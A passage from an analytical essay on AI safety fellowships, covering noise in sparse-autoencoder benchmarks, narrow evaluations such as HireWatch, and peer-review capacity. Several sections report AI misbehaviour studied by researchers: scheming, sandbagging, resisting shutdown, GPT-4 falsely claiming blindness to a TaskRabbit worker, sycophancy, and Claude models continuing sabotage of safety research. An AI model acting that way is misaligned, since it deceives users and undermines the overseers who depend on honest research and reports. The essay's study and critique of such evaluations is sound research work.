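Different training seeds also produced different winners. For nine of the 34 scores, a different variant came first in each of the three rounds of training. Another sixteen scores had two winners, and the remaining nine had the same winner every round. If all four variants were equally good, about 13 scores (3/8) would have three different winners and about two (1/16) would have the same winner every round, so the scores as a whole do contain some information about which variant is better. But the nine with three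 different winners include SCR and TPP at their standard settings, and a researcher who trained each variant only once would have seen one clear winner on each score and no sign that it depended on the seed.

Chanin makes a strong case that researchers should stop using TPP and SCR, but that would leave RAVEL as the only one of the six metrics that can detect a broken decoder. SAEBench's version of RAVEL works only with Gemma-2-2B. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder so that its features no longer matched their patterns, the sparse probing score fell only from 0.858 to 0.857. Sae-probes and automated interpretability did not detect the damage either, because all three metrics use only the encoder, while TPP, SCR and RAVEL all detected it.

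The audit also weakens SAEBench's result for Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR and TPP were two of the five metrics on which they did best. It doesn't overturn the result, because SAEBench mainly reported scores for removing 20 features, and SCR still tracked quality at that setting in Chanin's synthetic test.

### When a gain is only noise

Suppose a paper tests an old SAE and a new variant once each on TPP top-50, and reports a gain of 0.03. If the standard deviation of a single score is *s*, the standard deviation of the difference between two scores is *s*√2. Chanin estimated *s* from only five runs, so the test has to allow for error in *s* as well. The appropriate multiplier for 95% confidence is 2.78 (from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom), which gives:

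smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × *s* ≈ 3.93*s*

With *s* = 0.021, the threshold is 0.083, and the reported gain of 0.03 is little more than a third of that. Two tests of the same SAE would differ by 0.03 or more about a third of the time. The new variant might still be better, but the paper contains no good evidence that it is.

The threshold varies between SAEs. Chanin says the noise differs by up to about a factor of two across the four SAEs in the study, but the appendix shows a much wider range for TPP top-50, from 0.003 on an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.025 on a smaller SAE for Gemma. On the Llama SAE, a gain of 0.03 would be well above the threshold of 0.012. Researchers therefore need to measure the noise on their own SAEs rather than rely on the figure of 0.083.

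By Chanin's formula, testing each SAE three times lowers the threshold to 2.27*s*, or 0.048, and testing it five times lowers it to 1.46*s*, or 0.031. (The appendix gives 1.6*s* and 1.0*s*, which don't follow from the formula and are too low.) A gain of 0.03 would need six runs of each SAE to pass the threshold. SAEBench's advice to train every variant at several levels of sparsity has a similar effect if the gain appears at all of them, so papers that follow it are less likely to mistake noise for a gain than those that compare single scores.

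Selection adds to the problem, because researchers usually try several versions and report the best. If seven equally good variants are each tested once and their scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that all seven score less than *z* standard deviations above the average is Φ(*z*)⁷, where Φ(*z*) is the chance for a single variant. That equals one half when *z* = 1.32, so half the time the best score is more than 1.32 standard deviations above average by luck alone.

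A researcher who tries seven equally good variants and reports the best one should expect a gain of 1.35 standard deviations, which is 0.028 for TPP top-50. The imagined paper's gain of 0.03 is very close to that.

The same calculation applies to a whole literature. The best of 50 equally good variants looks about 2.25 standard deviations better than average, and the best of 100 about 2.51, so doubling the number of papers from 50 to 100 adds only about a quarter of a standard deviation to the winner's apparent advantage. Testing every SAE four times and averaging the results halves the noise, which halves that apparent advantage. Better testing would therefore reduce this error much more than publishing fewer papers would.

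Repeating the tests also takes little compute or money. Chanin's study of reseed noise, which covered four SAEs, used about 40 GPU-hours and $30 of calls to OpenAI's models. Repeating the training takes more compute but often matters more. In the comparison of close Matryoshka variants, the training seed explained 71% of the variation in one-feature sparse probing, while the choice of variant explained only 5%.

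### Doubts about SAEs themselves

Better benchmarks would have limited value if SAEs were the wrong tool. Kantamneni and colleagues, also working at MATS, tested SAEs on probing, where a simple classifier uses a model's activations to detect a property of the input, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They collected 113 datasets and tested whether adding SAEs to the standard methods would improve a researcher's results. For each dataset, they selected the method that did best on validation data, with and without SAEs among the options, and compared the two selections on fresh test data.

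SAE probes were chosen on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including them among the options slightly lowered the average test score. They gave no average advantage when data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled, which were conditions where Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help. They also often did worse than ordinary probes when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but did not activate on the French translation.

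Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues showed how an unequal comparison could produce such a result. When SAE probes could use every word of a text and ordinary probes only the last one, the SAEs' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When the ordinary probes could also use every word, the rate fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels said they had repeatedly been fooled by promising results until they found a strong enough method to compare with.

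Kantamneni and colleagues also tested eight SAE designs, the seven in SAEBench and the original 2023 version. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend across more than a year of new variants was not statistically significant. Probing is only one use of SAEs, and they did not regard their results as a case against the whole approach.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had invented two of the seven types, reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that SAEs did worse than simple linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. Partly because of this, the team made basic SAE research a lower priority. It published the results informally because it did not think they would make a good paper, so a count of papers would miss one of the most influential findings about SAEs.

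Later work raised more basic doubts about SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in synthetic data. Chanin found that an SAE with random weights scored 0.744 on sparse probing, compared with 0.858 for a trained one. Training helped, but an SAE that has learned nothing can still get a respectable-looking score.

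SAEs became popular because a model's neurons seemed unreadable, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that neurons can describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE features do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, looked at both what activates each neuron and what the neuron contributes to the model's output. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and a question about the Gospels, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

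If neurons are this readable, the field may not need SAEs or the many variants that refined them. The company Goodfire has taken this idea furthest. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue for studying a model directly "rather than through a learned proxy". Curt Tigges, the lead author, previously co-wrote SAEBench.

The argument is unresolved. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep their predictions almost intact. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons could steer a model about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers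 trained on labelled examples.

Large teams have moved on to other questions. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that Anthropic's team had shifted over the past year from breaking models down into interpretable components to work that could help safety within 18 months. A fellow who now starts another SAE variant may be improving a score that few of the intended users still follow.

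### The same programmes found the problem

Defenders of the fellowships can fairly reply that fellows and alumni also did much of the work that exposed these problems. MATS hosted or supported SAEBench, the probing study and Chanin's audit, and Shone was an Anthropic fellow. Short projects can therefore produce good negative results as well as small positive ones. Cutting the programmes in 2024 would have meant fewer variants, but the field might also have kept comparing SAEs on reconstruction for longer.

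SAEBench introduced TPP and SCR in March 2025, but Chanin's audit did not appear until 14 months later. By then, Google DeepMind had turned away from basic SAE research. Anyone who used those two scores to choose a variant in the meantime may have based their work on the wrong one.

Auditing the benchmark also took far more computing than a typical variant needs. Chanin's reported experiments add up to roughly 700 to 850 GPU-hours, and Chanin estimates that the whole project used two to three times as much. Training the four close variants three times each took 36 GPU-hours. The audit was probably worthwhile because it can serve every paper that uses the benchmark, but a fellow with twelve weeks and a fixed budget would find a variant much easier to finish.

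The people who checked these methods were largely the people who had built them. Nanda worked on Gated, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, and then on SAEBench, the probing study and Google DeepMind's negative results. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, the lead author on Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, also worked on the probing study and the negative results. They deserve credit for publishing evidence against their own methods, but the overlap also means that the field's ability to check work on SAEs depended heavily on a few experts.

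## Narrow evaluations and benchmarks

Researchers who build SAE variants can compare them on SAEBench, but those who study model behaviour often write a new test for each paper. Critics call many of these evaluations narrow because each one covers a single behaviour, takes its prompts from a few templates and reports scores for models that will soon be out of date.

### How a small team builds an evaluation

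*HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026), a MATS project from November, tested whether AI models obey US employment law when they help to prepare a job interview. The team needed a behaviour it could score without much argument, and a lawyer can judge an interview question more directly than a decision not to hire someone. Federal law restricts what employers may ask applicants about matters such as disability, religion and pregnancy. The team compiled 50 unlawful and 150 lawful questions, and tied each unlawful one to a statute, a regulation or official guidance.

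Nine US attorneys then checked the labels. They agreed with 97.7% of the labels on lawful questions and 86.7% of those on unlawful ones. At least one attorney disagreed with the labels on 18 of the 50 unlawful questions, mostly because the answer depended on context. For example, a question might be evidence of an intent to discriminate without being illegal by itself.

In each trial, a model reads about a job and picks 25 questions from the bank. Three versions of the prompt give increasing detail about the job. Four others add a memo that pushes the model towards unlawful questions, such as one from an insurer that will not accept pre-existing conditions. The team also tried four levels of legal reminder, from none at all to about 1,700 tokens of legal text. With 18 models, 20 jobs and five random seeds, that makes:

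18 × 7 × 4 × 20 × 5 = 50,400 trials

The score is the share of chosen questions that are unlawful, so a model that picked at random would average 25%. With no memo and no reminder, none of the 18 models scored above 6.6%. Under the insurance memo, GPT-4o-mini reached 41.7%, or about ten unlawful questions per interview, while the much newer GPT-5.4 scored 0.6%. Legal reminders reduced violations but did not eliminate them. Human resources professionals also complied less with the law under pressure, though several models did substantially worse.

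Some of these numbers depend on scoring choices. A refusal counts as zero violations, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average fell from 2.47% to 0.10% when the team dropped answers that did not list exactly 25 questions, but the ranking of the models barely changed.

The number of trials makes the test look broader than it is. The trials come from 560 combinations of job, memo and reminder, which all use the same 200 questions and fictional employer. Another 50,000 trials would make the averages more precise but would not show whether a model obeys the law when it writes a job advert.

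The scores will also become outdated quickly. GPT-5.4 was the newest OpenAI model in the study, and by September the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had published a test of GPT-6 Astra. The code and data are public, so the question bank could stay useful for longer, but only if someone reruns it on newer models.

### What becomes of benchmarks

Few benchmarks seem to become shared standards. In April 2026, *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) listed 195 AI safety benchmarks, the earliest from 2018.

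| | Benchmarks | Share of 195 |
|---|---|---|
| In the "popular" tier | 7 | 4% |
| English only | 165 | 85% |
| Stale code repository | 137 | 70% |
| Stale dataset on Hugging Face, a hosting site | 96 | 49% |
| Listed as a preprint | 46 | 24% |

A benchmark enters the popular tier if researchers treat it as a standard or cite it heavily. Solanke sorts the other 188 by complexity.

Solanke also reports that 36% of the benchmarks exist only as preprints, but the catalogue lists 46 preprints among its 195 benchmarks, or 24%. The 36% figure probably excludes benchmarks with no recorded venue, which would leave about 128.

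These figures are weaker evidence of poor quality than they look. A finished dataset may need no updates, so a repository with no recent changes can still work. A preprint can also be very influential. AdvBench, a set of harmful requests for testing whether attacks get past a model's safeguards, has more than 2,600 citations but never appeared at a conference or in a journal. Its many users may well have found its worst flaws, though they may also have carried those flaws into their own work.

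### Scores that share a name

Solanke's more serious complaint is that benchmarks use the same names for different measurements. For example, three benchmarks report a "safety score", but NESSiE's measures whether a model withholds forbidden information, CASTLE's averages several aspects of safety for individual students, and MedSafetyBench's is a weighted score for medical safety. Similarly, a high refusal rate is good on a benchmark of harmful requests but bad on OR-Bench, which measures how often models refuse safe ones. Solanke gives many such examples but does not measure how common the problem is. It could affect much of the field, since Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics.

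Even a clearly defined score can leave out what a reader wants to know. NESSiE pairs cases where a model should withhold information with cases where it should provide it. A model that handles 80% of each kind of case correctly could get both cases right in anywhere from 60% to 80% of the pairs, depending on how often its mistakes fall in the same pairs. A model that always refuses gets 100% for safety but handles no pair correctly. NESSiE also reports the share of pairs handled correctly, but a benchmark that reports only safety would rank the model that always refuses first.

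When papers use different metrics, their results can't be pooled into a more precise estimate. If five teams each test a model on 200 comparable prompts with the same metric, pooling the 1,000 results cuts the margin of error by more than half. If each team invents its own metric, the field gets five estimates of slightly different things, each with the margin of error of a 200-prompt test.

Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, shows how this happens. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which MATS lists among its fellows' work, tested whether assistants favoured a user's beliefs over the truth. At least three more measures appeared in 2026:

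- *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) rates a whole conversation on eight items, each from 1 to 5.
- *SyPS* (2026) measures how often a model is sycophantic under a neutral prompt, and separately how much that changes with the wording.
- *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) ranks ten models on a scale of its own, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the least sycophantic.

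Nobody could use these scores to tell whether models became less sycophantic between 2023 and 2026. But some of the variety is useful. *SyPS* found that some models are only moderately sycophantic under a neutral prompt but change a lot when the user seems upset or wants approval. A single average would hide this difference. New measures would be easier to interpret if researchers also ran an older measure on the same models.

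### Whether there is a flood

The number of new benchmarks in the catalogue rose by 307% in 2023, from an implied 14 to a peak of 57. It then fell by 18% in 2024, to about 47, and more steeply in 2025, to fewer than 39. The fellowships were growing during this decline, which is evidence against the idea that their cohorts drove the production of benchmarks.

Solanke attributes the surge in 2023 to the release of GPT-4, and thinks the field is now moving from making benchmarks to refining them. That may be partly right, but the fall in Solanke's count of new benchmarks in 2025 is hard to reconcile with the doubling of safety papers at the three main machine learning conferences that year. If the count is complete, the number of new benchmarks per safety paper fell by around 60% or more in a single year.

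A lag in cataloguing is the more likely explanation for much of the fall in 2025. Solanke used a February 2026 version of the catalogue, so benchmarks from the previous autumn had had only a few months to attract attention. The smaller fall in 2024 is easier to believe, because those benchmarks had been public for at least a year.

The catalogue could also miss a surge in narrow evaluations, because most never become benchmarks. MATS (2025) lists 14 posters in the evaluations track of its summer cohort, and only two, on Bloom and ImpossibleBench, clearly describe a benchmark. Many of the others used a test to answer one question, such as whether Claude sabotages code. Solanke doesn't separate fellowship work from the rest either, so the trend doesn't show how much the cohorts contribute.

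### Lessons from a chimp

The best-known criticism of safety evaluations is about their methods rather than their number. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) reviewed the evidence that AI models scheme, that is, covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. All twelve authors worked at UK AISI, so the criticism came from inside the field.

"Lessons from a Chimp" compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimp called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and researchers collected such stories without asking how often apt combinations of signs would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimp, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Funders withdrew after Terrace published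 the results.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdote in research on scheming. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 tried to hire a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and falsely claimed to be blind. Retellings often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

Summerfield and colleagues also object to missing or weak controls. In one study of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did, which may show only that they follow instructions. In studies where a model resists being shut down, it often has two conflicting instructions, so they suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story. If a model also wavers when one instruction favours dessert A and other information favours dessert B, its wavering over shutdown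 is weak evidence of a wish to survive.

Their last worry is that a small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the papers, and that these authors belong to a close community that expects very powerful AI soon. As far as they could tell, none of the studies they reviewed as evidence of scheming had been through formal peer review. Transformer adds that in the Bay Area, researchers, funders and company staff are often friends, housemates or partners. People in such a group can check each other's code quickly, but they may be slow to question assumptions they share.

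The critique is convincing that a handful of striking transcripts cannot establish how often models scheme, but it is less convincing as a case against the fellowships. Several of its main examples come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Apollo Research, and would exist without the fellowships. Summerfield and colleagues also single out the paper on emergent misalignment for testing carefully when a harmful behaviour generalises. In that study, training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in unrelated conversations. One of the paper's authors, Daniel Tan, was a MATS fellow.

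Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for scheming outside the laboratory in *Scheming in the wild*. They searched more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X and found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Some involved behaviour previously reported only in experiments. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest doesn't fully explain the increase. But the 698 include related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction, and people post the cases that surprise them. The incidents show that some of the behaviour happens in ordinary use, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

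### The case for quick, narrow tests

Summerfield and colleagues concede that the chimp comparison is imperfect because apes stayed the same for decades, while models change every few months. A study that waits for every possible control may appear after the model it examines has gone out of use. They therefore accept that researchers should sometimes publish early, though they think the field has gone too far in favouring speed. Anthropic points out that evaluations can also stop being useful, either because they leak into the training data of later models or because they become too easy to measure anything of interest.

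Narrow tests can also find failures that broader ones miss. UK AISI gave four Claude models opportunities to sabotage safety research, and none did so unprompted. A narrower test started the models partway through a task in which earlier actions had already begun to undermine the research. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3%, and a preview of Opus 4.7 in none.

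Some of the institute's own earlier criticism applies to this set-up, since the researchers supplied the first bad steps. Still, all four models faced the same situation, so the situation alone can't explain a difference between them. A gap between 7% and 3% would be convincing with 500 runs per model, but could easily be chance with 100.

*HireWatch* is a clearer case. Anyone who tested the 18 models without the memos would have concluded that they nearly always avoid unlawful questions. Nghiem and colleagues found no reliable link between a model's score without a memo and how much worse it did with one, so testing without memos could not have identified the models that would fail.

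The Alignment Journal does not accept stand-alone evaluations, but AI companies and governments use them. The sabotage tests build on Petri, a tool in which one AI model plays out scenarios with the model under test and another scores the transcripts. According to Anthropic, Petri came out of its Fellows Program and has been part of the safety assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Petri was also the subject of a MATS poster in summer 2025. According to the poster's abstract, it would cut the time needed to build a test from weeks to 10 to 20 minutes.

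Bloom, from the same cohort, goes further towards automating narrow evaluations. A researcher describes one behaviour, and Bloom generates the scenarios and measures how often the behaviour occurs and how severe it is. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) released results for four behaviours on 16 models and found that Bloom's scores correlated strongly with their own judgements. Tools like these could standardise tests that teams now build separately, but they also let one fellow produce far more of them. They help less with the slower work of deciding what counts as a failure, for which the *HireWatch* team needed nine attorneys, who still disagreed about a third of the unlawful questions.

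## Who reviews the papers

*HireWatch* had nine attorneys check its labels before publication. Few fellowship papers get this much expert scrutiny. A typical paper first gets comments from a mentor, and may later get comments on a forum and reviews from a workshop, conference or journal. Its authors can also post a preprint without submitting it for review.

### Mentors, forums and workshops

Mentors see a project first and usually know it best. Kane and Jiao met theirs for just under an hour a week, or about eleven hours over a twelve-week programme, which is probably more time than any later reviewer will spend. A mentor can also stop a flawed experiment before anyone writes it up. But mentors mostly see the results that fellows bring to meetings. Few are likely to have time to read the code, and reading it matters more now that AI agents write it. Mentors are also badly placed to judge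 whether a project was worth doing, because they often proposed it and may be co-authors.

Comments on a forum post can arrive within hours, or never. The Alignment Journal, a new journal for research on AI alignment, argues that a few papers online attract deep scrutiny, while all but the most popular often get no thorough expert review. Nobody has a duty to comment, and universities give no credit for it. Voting is much easier than writing a careful technical comment on a paper, which can take an afternoon. The journal's launch announcement on the forum LessWrong had 89 points before it had any comments, though an announcement gives readers less to correct than a paper would. Public criticism is also risky for junior researchers, who may later want a job with the person they criticise.

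Workshop organisers at least find reviewers, often from the same subfield. NeurIPS (2026) suggested a submission date of 29 August for workshops that meet from 11 to 13 December, so a fellow can present a result about three and a half months after submitting it. The Alignment Journal considers workshops' quality filters poor. Low standards do less harm at a workshop because authors can later revise the paper and submit it to a conference. Low standards become a problem when readers treat acceptance as proof that someone has checked the result.

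The number of NeurIPS workshops has also grown, from 63 in 2025 to 102 this year, even though NeurIPS turned down more than three-quarters of the proposals. It invited 1,021 people to review the proposals, mostly reviewers it had previously rated among its best, and recruited 353. They had to assess an average of at least 2.6 proposals each before any workshop could start looking for people to review its papers.

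### Conferences

Conferences have to find thousands of reviewers at once. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). ICML 2026 had over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026). The main language-processing conferences share a review system called ACL Rolling Review. *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (ACL Rolling Review, 2026) describes how its submissions outgrew its reviewers within a few months. The last column of the table assumes three reviews per paper.

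| Venue | Submissions | Reviewers | Reviews per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 21,921 | 3.0 |
| ACL Rolling Review, January 2026 | 10,518 | 8,633 | 3.7 |
| ICML 2026 | Over 24,000 | 17,000 | 4.2 |
| ACL Rolling Review, May 2026 | 17,087 | 10,636 | 4.8 |

Between January and May, submissions to ACL Rolling Review rose by 62% and the number of reviewers by 23%. The number of area chairs rose from 1,415 to 1,424, so the average chair's load grew from about 7 papers to 12. The organisers lowered the qualifications for reviewers and gave more reviewing to authors with several submissions. They admitted that this might make the reviews worse, and are now considering the first limit on submissions in the association's history. An ICML area chair with 16 papers, the most so far, described in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* (2026) having to find time for the work during the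 working day and at weekends.

The reviewing load may be far heavier at ICLR 2027. In a social media post, Hiemstra (2026) gave an unofficial figure of about 60,000 submissions, more than in all the conference's previous years combined. If the figure is right and each paper gets three reviews, ICLR will need 180,000 reviews. That would take 37,500 reviewers, even if each wrote an average of 4.8 reviews.

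Fellowship papers add little to reviewers' workload. If all of the estimated 220 papers a year had gone to ICML, they would have made up less than 1% of its submissions. Without them, about one reviewer in 25 would have had one fewer paper to review.

The overload still affects fellows because it determines who reads their work. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which used to review papers in one annual batch for its conference, moved to year-round submissions in October. It explained that when a conference assigns all its reviewers at once, it matches them by availability and not necessarily by expertise. This is a particular problem for young subfields. The three main machine learning conferences have accepted only nine papers on AI control since 2019, so most of their reviewers have probably never worked on it. These reviewers can notice a missing baseline but are unlikely to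 know that someone described trying the same idea in a forum post two years earlier.

New rules are also meant to make authors contribute reviews. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author who was also reviewing for the conference. For 2027, ICLR lets each author submit at most one paper that has no author qualified to review. This limit may affect fellows who work alone, but it normally won't affect those who write with an experienced mentor. The rule makes sense, but a mentor who co-writes papers with five fellows adds only one reviewer for all of those papers.

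### Preprint servers

Most fellowship papers can skip peer review by going straight to arXiv, the main preprint server for machine learning. Its moderators check whether a submission belongs there, which is much less work than reviewing it, but they are struggling too. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, roughly twice as many as two years earlier. From 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month. In its notice, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv called the cap a stopgap response to AI and complained of a growing number of thin, narrow papers. *Times Higher Education* reported that October's total still rose to 42,152, a record at the time.

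The cap stops individuals from posting papers in bulk, so the record number of submissions in its first month suggests that much of the growth comes from many people posting one or two papers each. Some teams may also have spread their submissions among co-authors. The cap will rarely affect fellows, who typically write about one paper each during a programme. The fellowships produce 220 papers a year, or about 18 a month, which is one in every 2,200 submissions to arXiv. These papers may well be narrow, but there are too few of them to have caused the strain.

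### Journals

General machine learning journals are one alternative. TMLR (Transactions on Machine Learning Research) takes submissions all year. It reported a median turnaround of 97 days for conference-length papers, compared with 126 days for NeurIPS in 2024 and more than 200 for the older *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. To protect its reviewers, TMLR gives each of them at most six reviews a year by default. That limits how many papers it can handle, and in June 2026, with submissions growing rapidly, it introduced annual quotas for authors.

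The Alignment Journal is a more direct response to the safety field's problems. Its advisers include Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at UK AISI. In September the journal was still inviting selected authors and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could submit.

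The journal pays its reviewers, and publishes a summary of the review with each accepted paper. It tested both ideas on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. Reviewers there could earn $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, and one reviewer per paper could earn another $100 for writing a "reviewer abstract". With an average of 2.5 reviews at $300 each, that comes to:

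2.5 × $300 + $100 = $850 per paper

The Alignment Journal expects to spend more itself, about $3,000 per paper. Under one schedule it has proposed, a reviewer earns $100 plus $20 a page, or twice that for an excellent review. The reviewer also earns $100 for each week before a four-week deadline and $300 for the abstract. For a 20-page paper, an ordinary review delivered a week early would earn $600, and an excellent one delivered two weeks early, with the abstract, would earn $1,500. Two such ordinary reviews and one such excellent review would cost $2,700.

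The reviewer abstracts, which the journal now calls review summaries, could be especially useful for incremental work. Conferences usually turn several days of expert reading into a decision to accept or reject. At ODYSSEY, an anonymous reviewer wrote that a paper on very wide neural networks was a fairly straightforward extension of known results but still useful. Rif Saurous wrote that another paper, a mathematical model of how general abilities emerge as AI models grow, did not explain why those abilities appear so suddenly. Busy readers need to know such things before starting a paper, but authors rarely put them in their abstracts.

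Readers get a summary only if the journal accepts the paper, so they don't learn what was wrong with the rest. Authors who can't agree on the summary's wording can withdraw the paper, which gives them some power to soften criticism, though the organisers saw very little conflict at ODYSSEY.

### What the Alignment Journal turns away

Much of what fellows write falls outside the scope of the Alignment Journal. In its September guidelines, the journal asks for a claim whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". It declines, without review, benchmark papers, evaluations that make no theoretical or conceptual advance, and interpretability findings with no formal claim about what they can establish. It is also unlikely to review governance work for now, which would exclude many of SPAR's policy projects.

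A typical paper on an SAE variant would almost certainly fail this test, since its main result is a better score. *HireWatch* probably would too, because its findings concern 18 particular models and one bank of questions. Kane and Jiao's paper could go either way. It presents a tool that works on a few models, which resembles the performance-driven training methods that the journal rejects, but Kane and Jiao might be able to build a more general argument around it. Chanin's audit of SAEBench is also a difficult case, because the journal wants more negative results, including refutations of published work, but much of the audit's importance depends on people using that benchmark.

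The Alignment Journal has good reason to be selective, because narrow evaluations date quickly and a careful review of one is useful for less time than a review of a theorem. Under its guidelines, the journal also welcomes rigorous studies of misalignment in frontier models, which some fellows produce. But most of the new reviewing capacity will go to theoretical work, while the fellowships mostly produce experiments. In October, the journal listed four papers under review. Three were mathematical, and the fourth surveyed the weaknesses of proposed ways to control a superintelligent AI.

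The scope also affects fellows' incentives. The journal is archival, so fellows can't also publish the same work at a conference, and those who want a well-known name on a CV may prefer NeurIPS to a journal that few employers outside the field have heard of. But the journal's parent organisation, Principles of Intelligence, also runs the PIBBSS Fellowship and could encourage its own fellows to aim for the journal's standard.

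### The cost of reviewing everything

Suppose the fellowships together produce about 200 papers a year, and a funder decides to pay for reviews of all of them. The bill would be $170,000 at ODYSSEY's rate and $600,000 at the rate the Alignment Journal plans. For comparison, a MATS cohort of 120 fellows, with a stipend of $19,200 and a computing budget of $24,000 each, costs:

120 × ($19,200 + $24,000) = $5,184,000

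Reviewing a year's papers from every fellowship would cost between 3% and 12% of what MATS spends on stipends and computing for a single cohort. The MATS figure excludes staff and offices.

At 0.4 papers per fellow, MATS spends about $108,000 on stipends and computing for each paper. The Alignment Journal estimates that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000, including salaries, so MATS is well within that range. Spending another $3,000 to check whether a paper is right would add less than 3% to its cost.

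If money were the only obstacle, the programmes could easily remove it. The total expert time needed also looks manageable. At three reviews per paper, 200 papers need 600 reviews, which would take 1,200 working days a year if each review took a generous two full days. Safety organisations employ about 600 full-time technical researchers, who together work roughly 132,000 days a year, so the reviews would take less than 1% of their time.

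Averages understate the difficulty, because most of those 600 people can't judge most of the papers. In a hypothetical subfield with 60 new papers a year and 15 people who know it well, three reviews per paper would mean 12 reviews a year for each person, twice TMLR's default limit. Those 15 people are also the obvious mentors for next year's fellows. If the number of papers doubles, either they write 24 reviews each or people who know the subject less well do some of the reviewing.

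Paying experts to review papers helps only if it changes what they do. For a review that takes two days, $600 is about $38 an hour, which is unlikely to tempt a senior researcher at an AI company. The Alignment Journal expects that rules will prevent some foreign students and most staff at government bodies such as UK AISI from accepting payment, and offers to donate their fees to charity instead. "Lessons from a Chimp" contains some of the field's most thorough criticism of evaluations, and the people who wrote it would be excluded from payment.

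There is little evidence so far on how paying reviewers affects reviewing. First reviews at ODYSSEY arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to reply to authors after the conference, and the organisers couldn't tell how much of the promptness was due to the payment and how much to the deadline. In October, the four papers on the Alignment Journal's list needed nine reviewers in total and had three, with none for two of the papers. The journal had only just opened to everyone, so this may mean little, but offering payment had not filled the places immediately.

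Payment could do more by widening the pool of reviewers. The Alignment Journal looks for reviewers in neighbouring disciplines and lets any researcher volunteer to review a particular paper, subject to an editor's approval. A statistician from outside the field could have spotted that a small gain on a noisy SAE score meant nothing. Reviewers could also come from among former fellows. MATS alone has trained more than 500 researchers, and $600 may matter more to them than to their old mentors.

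The programmes could also ask more of their current mentors. A cohort of 120 fellows produces about 48 papers at MATS's usual rate, and these need 144 reviews. MATS had 100 mentors for its summer 2026 cohort. If each of them reviewed two papers from other streams, which would take perhaps four days, the programme would have more reviews than it needed. Some mentors would refuse, and others work on subjects too far from the papers. Reviewers from the same programme may also share the authors' assumptions, which was one of Summerfield and colleagues' worries about research on scheming. Their reviews would still catch ordinary mistakes in design and statistics, and writing them might make mentors warier of approving weak projects.

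### AI reviewers

AI can already provide the cheapest reviews. For its 2026 meeting, the AI conference AAAI gave each of the 22,977 papers under full review one clearly labelled AI review, with no score or recommendation. According to the Alignment Journal's survey of such experiments, each review cost less than a dollar, and the whole job took less than a day. The total was less than the journal expects to spend on reviewing eight papers.

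In a survey with 5,834 responses, people rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures of quality. The largest advantages included finding technical errors and raising points that nobody had considered. Of the reviewers, 46.6% said the AI caught problems that humans would struggle to catch, and 49.4% said it missed things that humans would notice. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation. The survey measured opinions, so it doesn't show how many real errors the AI found or missed.

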